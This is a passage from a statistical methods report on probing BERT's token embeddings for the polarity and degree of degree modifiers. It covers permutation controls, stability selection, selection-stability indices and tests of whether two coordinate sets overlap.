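Label permutation shows what the whole procedure yields when there is nothing to find. The researcher shuffles the polarity labels among the 98 words, which keeps the class sizes the same but breaks any connection between label and embedding. She then repeats every step, including choosing λ and selecting coordinates, and records the test accuracy and the number of coordinates selected. After, say, 999 shuffles, she counts how many did at least as well as the real labels. The p-value is that count plus one, divided by 1,000.

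The number of coordinates is as informative as the accuracy. With 78 words, the correlation between a coordinate and random labels has a standard error of about 0.11. Among 768 independent coordinates, about six would have an absolute correlation above 0.3 by chance, so an L1 probe can find coordinates to select even when the labels are shuffled. Some of those coordinates will recur across folds because the training sets overlap. If shuffled labels typically gave eight recurring coordinates, a list of 20 from the real labels would be longer than expected by chance, but a good part of it could still be noise.

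A shuffled-label control must repeat every step, including coordinate selection. A common mistake is to select coordinates with the real labels and shuffle the labels only for the final fit. The selected coordinates are then already related to the real labels in this sample, while no equivalent search through the 768 candidates is done for the shuffled labels. This makes the real result look better than it is.

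A small p-value would show only that the embeddings are related to the labels. Shuffling the labels also breaks their connection with word frequency, so a probe that reads frequency would pass the test. Researchers can guard against this by shuffling labels only among words of similar frequency. But no shuffling removes the concern that BERT's own embeddings helped to produce the labels, which gives the real labels an advantage over the shuffled ones.

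### Control tasks and selectivity

Hewitt and Liang proposed a related check in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019). For part of speech, they randomly assigned each word in the vocabulary a tag that stayed the same wherever the word occurred. *Dog* might always count as a verb and *run* always as a preposition. A probe can do well on this control task only by memorising each word's tag. They called the difference between a probe's accuracy on the real task and on the control task the probe's selectivity. A probe with high accuracy on both has low selectivity, and its success on the real task may come more from memorisation than from information readily available in the vectors.

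The method relies on the same words appearing in the training and test sentences. This never happens with token embeddings, because each modifier has one vector and belongs to one fold. Memorising the training words does not help with the test words, so control accuracy on the test words would be at chance, however flexible the probe. Selectivity would then be accuracy minus chance, which label permutation already provides.

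A control task is informative on the training words. Without a penalty, the probe would score 100 per cent on both real and random labels, so its selectivity would be zero. With the penalty that gave 79.2 per cent on the real labels, its accuracy on random labels is unknown. A result of 75 per cent would mean that nearly all of the training accuracy reflected the probe's freedom to choose among 768 coordinates, while 55 per cent would mean that the penalty had limited memorisation.

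### How precise the accuracy is

A test accuracy of 74.7 per cent means that about 73 of the 98 words got the right label. Treating the words as independent, the standard error is

√(0.747 × 0.253 / 98) = 0.044

and the 95 per cent interval extends about 9 percentage points either way, from 66 to 83 per cent. For degree, the interval runs from about 63 to 81 per cent. The difference of 2.4 points between the two properties is thus far too small to support a claim that BERT's embeddings represent one better than the other.

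If the two polarity classes were equal in size, the probe's accuracy of 74.7 per cent would be almost five standard errors above chance. If two thirds of the words were affirmative, the majority rule would score about 67 per cent, just inside the interval. Both rules are tested on the same 98 words, so they can be compared directly on the words that only one of them classifies correctly. Suppose the probe alone is right on 20 words and the majority rule alone on 12. A split at least that uneven, in either direction, would occur by chance about one time in five.

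The true uncertainty is larger because the words are not independent. *Extremely* and *incredibly* are close in meaning and probably have similar embeddings, so a probe that gets one right is likely to get the other right too. The effective sample is therefore smaller than 98 words. Keeping near-synonyms in the same fold would test whether the probe can generalise to modifiers unlike those it trained on.

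### Other ways to select coordinates

Dalvi and colleagues used a method they call linguistic correlation analysis. They trained elastic-net classifiers on the vectors of translation models and language models, then ranked the coordinates by the absolute size of their coefficients. To test the ranking, they set all but 10 per cent of the coordinates to zero. For English part of speech in the translation model, the classifier scored 93.5 per cent with all the coordinates, 69.8 per cent with only the top-ranked 10 per cent, and 15.8 per cent with only the bottom 10 per cent, so the ranking did identify the coordinates the classifier relied on.

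But Dalvi and colleagues then trained new classifiers on each group of coordinates alone. Accuracy was 89.1 per cent with the top 10 per cent of coordinates and 80.6 per cent with the bottom 10 per cent, so the coordinates that the original classifier had almost ignored contained most of the information it needed. They concluded that the information is spread across the network, though unevenly.

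This is strong evidence against treating a probe's support as the location of a property. The same test would be easy to run on the polarity probe by deleting its 20 coordinates and refitting on the other 748. If accuracy stayed near 75 per cent, the 20 coordinates would be sufficient for that accuracy but not necessary.

Dalvi and colleagues also used linguistic correlation analysis to compare the top-ranked coordinates of different tags. They found some coordinates common to all forms of adjective and others specific to comparatives or superlatives. An elastic net is better suited than L1 alone to finding shared coordinates, because it doesn't force a choice between closely correlated ones.

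Torroba Hennigen and colleagues object to ranking coordinates by their coefficients, because coefficients depend on correlations between coordinates, the coordinates' variances and the penalty. They select coordinates by performance instead, starting with the one that best predicts the labels of held-out words, then repeatedly adding the one that most improves the prediction, up to 50. Training a separate probe for every candidate set would require about 38,000 probes for each property.

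They avoided this by using a Gaussian model. For each value of a property, such as past and present tense, they estimated the mean of every coordinate and the covariance of every pair. The model for any subset of coordinates uses just the means and covariances for that subset, so they only had to fit the full model once. Across 36 languages, they needed about 35 of 768 coordinates to capture most of what the method could find about a grammatical attribute in multilingual BERT. In fastText, which like BERT's embedding table stores one fixed vector per word, about 10 were enough.

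The 20 coordinates for polarity and 13 for degree are in the same general range as Torroba Hennigen and colleagues' BERT figure, but they are not directly comparable with it. That figure comes from the last layer of a multilingual model, not from token embeddings, and concerns attributes such as tense and number. Torroba Hennigen and colleagues also left out any value with fewer than 100 different words in any part of their data, and the whole list of degree modifiers has only 98. With so few words, the estimated covariances would depend heavily on the prior assumptions the method uses to stabilise them.

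Selecting coordinates by performance does not solve the problem of correlated coordinates either. If A and B are correlated, B adds little to the prediction once A is in the subset, so the procedure selects a different coordinate instead. The resulting small set predicts well, but it may be one of many that do.

*A Latent-Variable Model for Intrinsic Probing* (Stańczak, Torroba Hennigen and colleagues, 2022) dropped the Gaussian assumption, which fails for some of BERT's coordinates. It trained a linear probe while repeatedly setting random subsets of the coordinates to zero, so that one set of coefficients would work tolerably well for any subset. The method also learns the probabilities of keeping coordinates. One version keeps or drops each coordinate independently, and the other first draws the size of the subset.

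They tested the probes on 29 combinations of language and attribute. With 50 randomly chosen coordinates, the version that draws the size first had an average normalised mutual information of 0.18, against −0.18 for an ordinary linear probe with the other coordinates set to zero. A negative value means the probe's probabilities were worse than using the overall frequency of each label. With all 768 coordinates, the ordinary probe was slightly better, at 0.78 against 0.71, so the new method helps with comparing subsets but not with probing the whole vector.

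For six of the combinations, Stańczak and colleagues also trained a separate probe for each subset. These probes had an average normalised mutual information of 0.52 with 100 randomly chosen coordinates and 0.81 with all 768. A random eighth of the vector thus gave almost two thirds of the information that the probes could extract from the whole. This result, like Dalvi and colleagues' result with bottom-ranked coordinates, suggests that many different subsets can predict the same property.

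In *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023) train k-sparse probes, which use at most *k* coordinates. They set *k* before training each probe and vary it across probes to see how accuracy grows. They examine more than 100 features in seven Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. The coordinates are neurons inside the models' layers, not dimensions of a token embedding.

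They compared several ways of choosing the *k* neurons. The simplest picks the neurons whose average activations differ most between classes. Another ranks neurons by their coefficients in an L1 probe, and optimal sparse probing searches for the best set within a time limit. They then trained a new classifier on only the chosen neurons. The scores below are F1 scores, which range from 0 to 1 and combine the share of a classifier's positive predictions that are correct with the share of positive cases it finds.

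| Method | 1 neuron | 4 neurons | 8 neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 0.573 | 0.690 | 0.755 |
| Difference of class averages | 0.832 | 0.874 | 0.890 |
| L1 ranking | 0.818 | 0.882 | 0.906 |
| Optimal sparse probing | 0.831 | 0.884 | 0.902 |

L1 ranking did about as well as the more elaborate search, so it is a sound way to build an accurate small classifier. But the two methods select neurons differently, and they can reach similar accuracy without choosing the same ones. Eight random neurons also scored 0.755. That score may be somewhat inflated, because Gurnee and colleagues first narrowed each layer to the 1,024 neurons with the largest differences between classes.

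Varying *k* can also reveal that a property is not sparse. When Gurnee and colleagues probed for false statements, probes with few neurons did poorly, and accuracy kept rising until about 1,024 neurons, where it reached 90 per cent in the best layer. Word prefixes and suffixes were also not sparse in the neurons, although probes with many neurons predicted them fairly well. Gurnee and colleagues suspect that dedicated neurons are unnecessary for these features because the token embedding already contains the information.

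A similar curve for polarity would be more informative than a single count of 20 coordinates. It would show the test accuracy of probes with 1, 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100 coordinates, selected separately in each training set, alongside that of probes with the same number of random coordinates. If the selected coordinates reached 75 per cent at *k* = 5 and random ones stayed near the majority rate up to 100, polarity would be concentrated in a few coordinates. If 20 random coordinates did nearly as well as the 20 selected ones, it would matter little which coordinates had been selected.

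## Choosing which coordinates count as stable

The stability threshold is the number of folds in which a coordinate must enter the support to count as stable. *Connecting degree and polarity* uses four out of five. The coordinates that reach the threshold form the stable set. The rule is meant to remove coordinates that enter the support in only one or two folds because of some peculiarity of the training words. It removes fewer of them than "four out of five" suggests, because the five training sets contain mostly the same words. Calculations below without a named source are this report's own.

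### How much the five training sets share

Splitting 98 words into five folds puts 19 or 20 words in each. Each training set leaves out one fold, so any two training sets share three folds, which contain 58 to 60 words, or about three quarters of each set. When two probes select the same coordinate, these shared words may be the reason both times.

The four-of-five rule can't remove a coordinate that depends on one word, which is the kind of accident one would most want it to catch. If a word has an extreme value in one coordinate, the probe might use that coordinate only when it trains on that word. Every word belongs to four of the five training sets, so the coordinate would enter the support in exactly four folds and pass. A coordinate that depends on two words together passes if both are held out in the same fold, but otherwise it enters the support in only three folds and fails.

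The overlap also rules out the obvious calculation of how many coordinates would pass by chance. If each probe picked 30 of the 768 coordinates at random, a given coordinate would enter one support with probability *r* = 30/768, or 0.039. With five independent picks, it would enter at least four supports with probability

5r⁴(1 − r) + r⁵ = 0.000011

Multiplying this by 768 gives about 0.01 coordinates expected by chance. If the picks are independent, a list of 20 would be overwhelming evidence that the probes had found something, but the picks are independent only if the training sets are.

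A rough model shows how much this matters. In it, the labels are shuffled, and a coordinate enters the support when its correlation with the shuffled labels is strong enough to pass a cut-off that admits 30 coordinates on average. Because two training sets share three quarters of their words, a coordinate's correlations in the two sets are correlated at about 0.75. Treating these correlations as normally distributed gives the last column below.

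| Stability threshold | Coordinates passing by chance, independent folds | Coordinates passing by chance, overlapping folds |
|---|---|---|
| 3 of 5 | 0.4 | 18 |
| 4 of 5 | 0.01 | 8 |
| 5 of 5 | 0.0001 | 3 |

In this model, about eight coordinates pass the four-of-five rule when there is no signal, nearly a thousand times as many as the independent calculation gives. The model is crude, because an L1 probe doesn't select coordinates one at a time by their correlations, and competition between correlated coordinates makes the probe's choices less repeatable. The figure of 30 coordinates per probe is also an assumption, since Bylinina and colleagues do not report how many each probe used. For polarity, 20 coordinates were each selected in at least four of the five folds, which implies an average of at least 16 per probe. The 13 for degree imply at least 10.

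So neither column can serve as the chance level for the published lists. Estimating that level requires permuting the labels and rerunning the whole procedure, including the count across folds.

### Stability selection

Statisticians have a method for this problem that comes with a guarantee. Meinshausen and Bühlmann (2008), in *Stability Selection*, proposed fitting the selection method to many random halves of the data and keeping the variables that enter often. For the polarity probe, the steps would be:

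1. Draw 49 of the 98 words at random, without replacement.
2. Fit the L1 probe to them and record which coordinates enter the support.
3. Repeat this about 100 times.
4. Keep every coordinate that enters in at least a share π of the fits.

In the general version each half-sample is fitted with a range of penalties, and a coordinate counts if its frequency reaches π at any of them. Under certain assumptions, the expected number of false selections then satisfies

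E[V] ≤ q² / ((2π − 1)p)

Here *V* is the number of coordinates in the stable set that are unrelated to the label, and E[V] is its average over repetitions of the study with new data. The number of candidate coordinates, *p*, is 768, and *q* is the average number that enter the support in one half-sample at one or more of the penalties used. The threshold π must be above one half.

| π | q = 20 | q = 30 | q = 60 |
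|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 2.6 | 5.9 | 23.4 |
| 0.8 | 0.9 | 2.0 | 7.8 |
| 0.9 | 0.7 | 1.5 | 5.9 |

At π = 0.8, the bound is about 2 false selections for *q* = 30 and about 8 for *q* = 60. Doubling the support size quadruples the bound, so the penalty affects the bound more than raising π from 0.8 to 0.9 does.

*Variable selection with error control* (2011), by Shah and Samworth, gets the square in the bound by comparing two halves with no words in common. The words are split at random into two halves many times, and a probe is fitted to each half. If a coordinate enters a half-sample support with probability *r*, it enters both with probability *r*², because the halves are independent. A coordinate that enters at least 80 per cent of all the fits misses at most 20 per cent of them. Since each split has two fits, those misses affect at most 40 per cent of the splits, so the coordinate enters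 both fits in at least 60 per cent. On average, it enters both in a share *r*² of the splits. By Markov's inequality, the probability that a non-negative quantity reaches a given value is at most its average divided by that value, which here is *r*²/0.6. With *r* = *q*/*p* for each coordinate, adding these probabilities over all *p* coordinates gives the bound.

### What the bound assumes

Meinshausen and Bühlmann's version requires the selections of the irrelevant variables to be exchangeable. *Controlling false discoveries in high-dimensional situations* (2014) explains that, in practice, each noise variable must have the same probability of selection. Their version also requires the probe to do no worse than random guessing, which is easy to accept.

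The assumption of equal selection probabilities is hard to accept for BERT's embeddings. Without standardisation, an L1 probe tends to select coordinates with large variance, and coordinates that track word frequency may be selected more often than others. Shah and Samworth removed the assumption by drawing the half-samples in complementary pairs, so that each pair splits the data in two. Their bound holds for any number of pairs, even one, whereas the original bound strictly applies only to the average over all possible half-samples.

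In exchange, their bound limits a slightly different quantity, the expected number of selected variables whose probability of entering a half-sample support is low, for example below the average *q*/*p*. They argue that dividing variables precisely into signal and noise does not help in understanding the method. This suits token embeddings rather well, because a low selection probability can be defined even if every coordinate carries some signal. Coordinates with no relation at all to a linguistic property may be rare, since Dalvi and colleagues could still predict parts of speech from the coordinates their classifier had ranked lowest.

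The observations must also be independent draws from one distribution, but near-synonyms such as *extremely* and *incredibly* are not independent. Keeping near-synonyms in the same half would reduce this problem. *2D Stability Selection* (2026), which extends the complementary-pairs bound, states that the penalty λ must be fixed in advance or computed from each half-sample alone. Tuning λ on all 98 words before drawing half-samples violates this condition.

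The bound is also often loose. In simulations, Shah and Samworth found that the share of splits in which a rarely selected variable enters both fits has a fairly regular distribution, with a peak and a smooth tail. Assuming that shape gives much lower limits. At π = 0.8, with a selection probability of 0.08 or less, their table gives a limit of 0.00118 false selections per variable, or about 0.9 for 768 coordinates, compared with 7.8 from the general bound with *q* = 60. Even at π = 0.6, the limit under this assumption is about 5.4.

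### Why the bound does not carry over to five folds

The formula does not apply to the "four of five" rule, because its derivation requires disjoint training sets and any two sets of 78 words from a list of 98 must overlap. In the rough model above, a coordinate enters two given supports with probability 0.014, about nine times the *r*² of 0.0015 that independence would give. With π = 0.8, the formula gives an average of at most 2 coordinates passing by chance, but the average in the model is 8.

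Beinrucker, Dogan and Blanchard (2014), in *Extensions of stability selection using subsamples of observations and covariates*, generalised the theory from half-samples to subsamples of any size, but the formula for half-samples still doesn't apply to training sets of 78. The five training sets of one cross-validation also come from a single partition of the words, which is too little to estimate a selection frequency.

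Stability selection on 98 words will select weakly related coordinates less often, because it works on halves of 49 words, where a correlation has a standard error of about 0.14, compared with 0.11 in 78 words. Shah and Samworth's main real example used a similarly small data set of 62 colon tissue samples, 40 of them tumours, with 1,908 gene measurements each. They kept 12 samples for testing and applied stability selection to the other 50, with an L1 logistic regression as the selection method, *q* = 8 and a limit of 0.5 expected false selections. With the general bound, the procedure selected 1.1 genes on average and the classification error was 21.7 per cent. With the version that adds the shape assumption, it selected 5.1 genes and the error was 15.8 per cent. Always answering "tumour" gave an error of 33.3 per cent. A comparable analysis of the degree modifiers might also end with a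 handful of coordinates per property instead of 20 and 13.

### A penalty that predicts well can select badly

The threshold and the penalty have to be chosen together, and cross-validation is a poor way to choose the penalty when the aim is a list of coordinates. Meinshausen and Bühlmann tested this on 115 samples of a bacterium, each with measurements of 4,088 genes. They shuffled the values of all but six genes across the samples, so only those six could still be related to the outcome. A linear regression with an L1 penalty tuned by cross-validation selected 14 of the shuffled genes. When they ranked genes by selection frequency, the first four were all unshuffled.

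Also varying the penalty at random across coordinates in each fit improved the results further, and all six unshuffled genes then ranked above every shuffled one. This variant could help with BERT's embeddings too, because each of two correlated coordinates would have the lower penalty in some fits.

### A stability index corrected for chance

A stable set lists the coordinates that recur, but it leaves out how much the supports disagreed otherwise. Nogueira, Sechidis and Brown (2018), in *On the Stability of Feature Selection Algorithms*, reviewed 15 measures of this agreement and found that none had all five properties they considered necessary. Many give higher values simply because the sets are larger. Their own index corrects for that. Let *f_j* be the share of *M* fits in which coordinate *j* enters the support, and let

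s_j² = (M / (M − 1)) f_j (1 − f_j)

This variance is zero for a coordinate that always enters or never does. The index is

Φ = 1 − [(1/p) Σ_j s_j²] / [(q/p)(1 − q/p)]

The denominator is the average variance expected if each fit's coordinates were chosen at random. Φ equals 1 when all the supports are identical and averages 0 for random choices. It equals Fleiss' kappa, a measure of agreement between raters, when each fit is treated as a rater that sorts coordinates into "in" and "out". Nogueira and colleagues adopt the usual scale for kappa, on which values below 0.4 are poor and values above 0.75 are excellent.

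The same list of 20 coordinates can occur at either end of that scale. In the invented cases below, five probes use an average of 30 coordinates each, and the four-of-five rule gives a list of 20.

| Coordinates in the stable set | Other coordinates in some support | Φ |
|---|---|---|
| 20, each in four folds | 70, each in one fold | 0.38 |
| 20, each in five folds | 16 in three folds, 1 in two folds | 0.82 |

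Anyone reading only "20 coordinates" has no way to tell these cases apart.

But the correction for chance assumes random choices, and overlapping training sets produce agreement even with shuffled labels. In the rough model with *q* = 30, Φ is about 0.34 when there is no signal. Half-samples and bootstrap samples of the same 98 words also overlap. The conventional ratings of "poor" and "excellent" therefore mean little here on their own, and it is more useful to compare Φ for the real labels with Φ for shuffled ones. Nogueira and colleagues also give confidence intervals, but these treat the fits as independent samples and would be too narrow for five folds.

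The index can help choose the penalty. In one experiment, Nogueira and colleagues simulated data with 50 irrelevant features and 50 relevant ones that had a correlation of 0.8 with each other. An elastic net tuned for prediction alone had a stability of 0.34. A stronger penalty raised this to 0.98 and left the classification error at 14 per cent. For the L1 penalty, also taking stability into account reduced the number of irrelevant features in the final set from 12 to 0, but the set missed 39 of the 50 relevant features, compared with 38 before. When relevant features are strongly correlated, an L1 penalty can therefore miss most of them even if it selects no irrelevant ones.

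Nouraie and Muller (2024), in *On the Selection Stability of Stability Selection and Its Applications*, turned this into a rule. They compute Φ over half-samples for a range of penalties and choose the weakest penalty with Φ of at least 0.75. If there is none, they choose the weakest penalty whose Φ lies within one standard deviation of the maximum. On simulated data with 50 observations and 500 variables, of which two mattered, the penalty with the lowest cross-validation error had a Φ in the poor range. They also plot Φ against the number of half-samples and stop adding half-samples once the curve levels off.

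### Signs, frequencies and new splits

The four-of-five rule counts non-zero coefficients whatever their sign, and *Connecting degree and polarity* does not report the signs. A coordinate could raise the probability of "affirmative" in two folds, lower it in two others and still pass. Such a coordinate has no consistent relation to polarity, and its coefficients are probably non-zero because it offsets other coordinates.

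Requiring a coordinate's coefficient to keep the same sign would remove few coordinates when folds overlap, because the words they share usually fix the sign. The requirement is more useful with half-samples. A coordinate unrelated to the label is as likely to enter with a positive coefficient as with a negative one, so positive and negative selections can be treated as separate variables, giving 1,536 variables instead of 768. This lowers the bound at π = 0.8 and *q* = 30 from 2.0 to 1.0.

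Five folds allow only six possible selection frequencies. Fifty complementary pairs give 100 fits, so the frequency moves in steps of one percentage point. The full list of frequencies shows whether a group of coordinates near 95 per cent is separated from the rest by a gap, or whether the frequencies decline smoothly and any cut-off is arbitrary. With 100 fits, a frequency of 80 per cent has a standard error of about 4 points from the random draws alone, so differences of a few points may be due to chance. More fits reduce this error and take little computing time, since Meinshausen and Bühlmann needed about ten seconds for 100 subsamples of a somewhat larger dataset. But Shah and Samworth recommend 50 pairs as the default, because their shape assumption may fail with more.

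A researcher who keeps the five folds can repeat the split with new random seeds. Suppose the five fits in a split behave roughly like independent draws, and a coordinate must be selected in at least four of them to make the published list. A coordinate selected in 70 per cent of fits over many splits will then make the list in only 53 per cent of splits, and one selected in 50 per cent of fits will make it in about one split in five. Repeating the split 100 times would give each coordinate a selection frequency based on 500 fits instead of five. Those fits would still not be independent evidence, because all 500 probes train on four fifths of the same 98 words. A coordinate that matches the labels by accident in those words will come out as stable under every seed.

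### What a strict or a lax threshold costs

A strict threshold keeps out coordinates that enter by accident, but it also drops useful ones, especially those that are correlated. If coordinate A enters 55 per cent of the fits and coordinate B enters the other 45 per cent, every fit contains one of them, but neither meets a threshold of 80 per cent. Meinshausen and Bühlmann point out that one can also count how often at least one member of a group enters, which would be 100 per cent here. A strict threshold also shortens the lists, which makes two lists less likely to share a coordinate.

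A looser threshold keeps more of the useful coordinates but also more accidental ones. In the table for overlapping folds, lowering the threshold from four out of five folds to three more than doubles the number of coordinates expected to pass by chance.

Which error is worse depends on what the list is for. A researcher naming a few coordinates as related to polarity should be strict, since each false entry is a false claim. But a strict threshold makes it easier to conclude that polarity and degree share no coordinates, because that conclusion also depends on the coordinates left off the lists. A natural check on the BERT result is whether the intersection stays empty at a threshold of three of five, and even at one of five.

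*Data-Adaptive Automatic Threshold Calibration for Stability Selection* (2025) sets the threshold from the data with an automated version of the elbow method, which looks for the bend in a curve. This avoids an arbitrary threshold and prevents a researcher from trying several and keeping the most attractive. But the threshold depends on the labels, so a permutation test has to recalculate it for every shuffle.

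### Fixing the threshold in advance

Meinshausen and Bühlmann report that results vary little for thresholds between 0.6 and 0.9. If that holds for BERT's embeddings, fixing a threshold in advance has almost no downside. If it doesn't, readers need to know that the results depend on the threshold. The following plan would suit the 98 modifiers.

1. Decide how many false selections to tolerate on average, for instance one per property, and set π to 0.8. The bound then allows a *q* of at most 21.
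2. Enforce *q* directly. In each half-sample, lower the penalty from its maximum and keep the first 21 coordinates that enter. This uses no information from outside the half-sample and gives polarity and degree the same allowance.
3. Draw 50 complementary pairs of 49 words. Keep the class proportions the same in each half, as Shah and Samworth did, because a half with very few negative words gives misleading selections. Keep near-synonyms together.
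4. Record these choices, with the random seed and the rule on signs, before fitting any probe to the real labels.
5. Run the procedure on the real labels and on several hundred shuffles of them. Publish the number of coordinates that pass in each case, and Φ for both.
6. Publish the selection frequency and the sign of all 768 coordinates for each property. Give the size of each stable set at 0.6, 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9, with the planned threshold as the main result.

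Bylinina and colleagues have released their code and data, so others could run this plan on the original word list. Anyone who does would need to publish the frequencies even if no coordinate reached 0.8. That could easily happen with 49 words per fit, and it would mean that the sample is too small to identify individual coordinates, whether or not the embeddings contain polarity.

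## Testing whether two coordinate sets are separate

The claim that BERT encodes polarity and degree separately rests on two lists of coordinates, one of 20 and one of 13, that do not overlap. Two random lists this short would usually not overlap either. Calculations without a named source are this report's own.

### What chance alone predicts

Fix the 20 polarity coordinates and draw 13 degree coordinates at random from the 768, without replacement. The first draw misses the polarity list with probability 748/768. If it does, the second misses with probability 747/767, and so on down to 736/756 for the thirteenth. The probability that all 13 miss is

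(748/768) × (747/767) × … × (736/756) = 0.71

The hypergeometric formula gives the probability of exactly *k* shared coordinates:

P(k) = C(20, k) × C(748, 13 − k) / C(768, 13)

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose *k* items from *n*.

| Shared coordinates | Probability |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.708 |
| 1 | 0.250 |
| 2 | 0.039 |
| 3 or more | 0.004 |

Randomly chosen lists of 20 polarity coordinates and 13 degree coordinates would share an average of 20 × 13 / 768, or 0.34, coordinates. An empty intersection is therefore the most likely outcome of random choice. It is also the smallest possible overlap, so no result with lists of these lengths could have shown that polarity and degree overlap less than chance predicts. For an empty intersection to be surprising at the 5 per cent level, each list would need about 47 coordinates, or the polarity list would need about 157 if the degree list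 stayed at 13.

Two or more common coordinates would have been some evidence of sharing, because the probability of finding that many by chance was only 0.04. Finding none is evidence against heavy sharing. If each degree coordinate has a probability *s* of also appearing on the polarity list, and the 13 coordinates behave independently, the probability that none appears there is (1 − s)¹³, which falls below 5 per cent once *s* exceeds 0.21. The result therefore makes it unlikely that the procedure tends to put more than about a fifth of the degree coordinates on both lists. A coordinate that BERT uses for both properties could still be missing from one list or both.

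The table shows how much more likely the two lists are to share no coordinates when a stricter stability threshold shortens them. The list lengths are invented, except for the published pair.

| Polarity list | Degree list | Expected shared | Probability of none |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 7 | 0.09 | 0.91 |
| 20 | 13 | 0.34 | 0.71 |
| 35 | 25 | 1.14 | 0.31 |
| 47 | 47 | 2.88 | 0.05 |
| 90 | 60 | 7.03 | 0.0004 |

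If keeping the coordinates selected in at least three of five folds gave lists of 35 and 25, an empty intersection would still not be unusual. Counting every coordinate selected in any fold might give lists of 90 and 60, and an empty intersection would then be very surprising. But many of those coordinates would be selected by chance, so the longer lists would add less evidence than the last column suggests.

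### Testing for more overlap than chance

Researchers who compare lists of coordinates usually test whether the lists overlap more than expected by chance. In *Same Neurons, Different Languages*, Stańczak, Ponti and colleagues (2022) asked whether multilingual models encode a grammatical category in the same coordinates for different languages. They studied 43 languages and 14 categories, such as number and tense, and selected the 50 most informative coordinates of the last layer for each language and category. They then compared the overlap between pairs of languages with the overlap between random sets, and corrected for the number of comparisons.

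On average, two languages shared about 20 per cent of their 50 coordinates. Multilingual BERT has 768 coordinates, so two random lists of 50 would share 3.3 on average, or 6.5 per cent. The overlap was significant in 40 per cent of language pairs for number, 8 per cent for tense and none for mood.

The result for mood does not show that languages encode mood in separate coordinates. If the correction covered all 105 language pairs for mood, a pair would need 11 shared coordinates to be significant. Two languages could then share ten, three times the number expected by chance, and still fail the test. Showing separation would require an overlap smaller than chance or smaller than an amount fixed in advance. Lists of 50 coordinates are long enough to test for an overlap smaller than chance, since two random lists have only a 0.03 probability of sharing none.

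### Coordinates are not equally likely to be selected

The hypergeometric calculation assumes that a probe with nothing to find would pick every coordinate equally often. Let *p_j* be the probability that coordinate *j* enters the polarity list and *q_j* the probability that it enters the degree list. If the two selections are otherwise independent, the expected number of shared coordinates is

Σ_j p_j q_j = (20 × 13)/768 + 768 × Cov(p, q)

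where Cov(p, q) is the covariance of the two probabilities across coordinates. The covariance is zero when all coordinates are equally likely, and positive when the same coordinates attract both probes.

A positive covariance is quite possible here, because both probes may tend to select coordinates that have a large variance or track word frequency. In the extreme case where both probes select only from the same 200 coordinates, they would share 1.3 on average, and the probability of sharing none would be 0.24. With 100 coordinates, that probability would fall to 0.04.

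So the uniform calculation may understate how surprising the published result is. If both probes strongly tended to select from the same hundred coordinates, an empty intersection would be evidence that the two sets are separate. Checking whether they did requires the embeddings.

Permuting the labels can give the right chance level if each word's two labels stay together. When the labels are associated, two probes trained on the same words will tend to pick some of the same coordinates, even if neither label has anything to do with the embeddings. If the labels were identical, the probes would pick exactly the same coordinates. A researcher should therefore shuffle the 98 pairs of labels among the words, keeping each pair intact, and rerun both selections. To keep the comparison fair, she would take the 20 most frequently selected coordinates for polarity and the 13 most frequently selected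 for degree in every shuffle. The share of shuffles in which the two lists don't overlap then replaces 0.71 as the chance level.

### How far a property overlaps with itself

Chance gives the lower reference point for an overlap. The upper one is the overlap between two lists for the same property. If two samples of modifiers gave entirely different polarity lists, the absence of degree coordinates from the polarity list would mean nothing. *Connecting degree and polarity* has no control of this kind, but its word list is enough to build one:

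1. Split the 98 modifiers at random into halves A and B, with near-synonyms in the same half.
2. Select a fixed number of coordinates for polarity in each half, and do the same for degree.
3. Count the coordinates shared by the two polarity lists, and those shared by the two degree lists. These are the self-overlaps.
4. Count the coordinates shared by polarity in A and degree in B, and by degree in A and polarity in B.
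5. Repeat this for many splits and average the counts.

We compare polarity in one half with degree in the other, so every overlap is between two coordinate lists selected using different words. With 15 coordinates per list, two lists would share 0.3 on average by chance. If polarity and degree share 0.3 on average and the two lists for each property share 10, the selected coordinates are largely separate. But if the two lists for each property share only 0.5, the lists are mostly noise and the comparison gives no evidence about BERT.

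The two reference points can go into one measure:

(cross-overlap − chance) / (self-overlap − chance)

The normalized overlap is 0 when two properties overlap no more than random lists do, and 1 when they overlap as much as one property does with itself. If polarity and degree have different self-overlaps, the first term of the denominator can be the geometric mean of the two. The measure is unstable when self-overlap is close to chance, so there is no point in computing it then.

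A planted test is stronger because the right answer is known in advance. The researcher picks 20 coordinates of the real embeddings and computes two artificial scores from them, with different coefficients for each score. She adds noise to the scores and turns them into labels, choosing the noise level so that the probes match the accuracies of the published ones. She then runs the whole procedure on these labels. Both artificial properties depend on the same 20 coordinates, so if the probes still select disjoint sets of coordinates in half of the trials, the procedure is too weak to support any claim of separation.

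### Units shared between syntactic phenomena

In *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units*, Kryvosheieva, de Varda and colleagues (2025) compared 67 English syntactic phenomena in seven language models with 1.5 to 7.2 billion parameters, and included a self-overlap control. For each phenomenon, they used 1,000 pairs of sentences, one grammatical and one not, and recorded the model's activations at the last token of each sentence. They ranked the units, which are coordinates of the layers' outputs, by how much the absolute activation differed between the two versions, and kept the top 1 per cent.

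| Comparison | Shared units |
|---|---|
| Same phenomenon, two halves of the sentence pairs | 63 to 95% |
| Different kinds of agreement | 15 to 23% |
| Agreement and other syntactic phenomena | 6 to 8% |
| Agreement and changes of word meaning | 13% |
| Grammatical sentences with arbitrary labels, two halves | 1.03% |

Two random sets, each containing 1 per cent of the units, would share about 1 per cent of their members, so the result for arbitrary labels is almost exactly at chance. The high self-overlap shows that the method finds much the same units again in new sentences, which makes the lower overlaps between phenomena informative. With a self-overlap of 80 per cent, an overlap of 20 per cent gives 0.24 on the measure above, and an overlap of 7 per cent gives 0.08. These values may be slightly too high, because the self-overlap comes from half as many sentence pairs as the other overlaps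 and would probably rise with more pairs.

Kryvosheieva and colleagues conclude that agreement is a meaningful category within the models, because a verb's agreement with its subject and a determiner's agreement with its noun share more units than either does with other phenomena. A comparison with word meaning makes this less clear. They replaced nouns or verbs in grammatical sentences with other words of similar length and frequency, and found that the units responding to these changes overlapped with the agreement units by 13.33 per cent. That is more than the overlap between agreement and the rest of syntax, and only about two percentage points below the lowest overlap between kinds of agreement. Some of the agreement units may therefore respond to any unexpected word.

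Even agreement and unrelated syntactic phenomena share six to eight times as many units as random sets would. Uniform chance is therefore too low a baseline in these models. A researcher who compared the overlap only with the 1 per cent expected by chance would conclude that almost all syntactic phenomena share units with one another.

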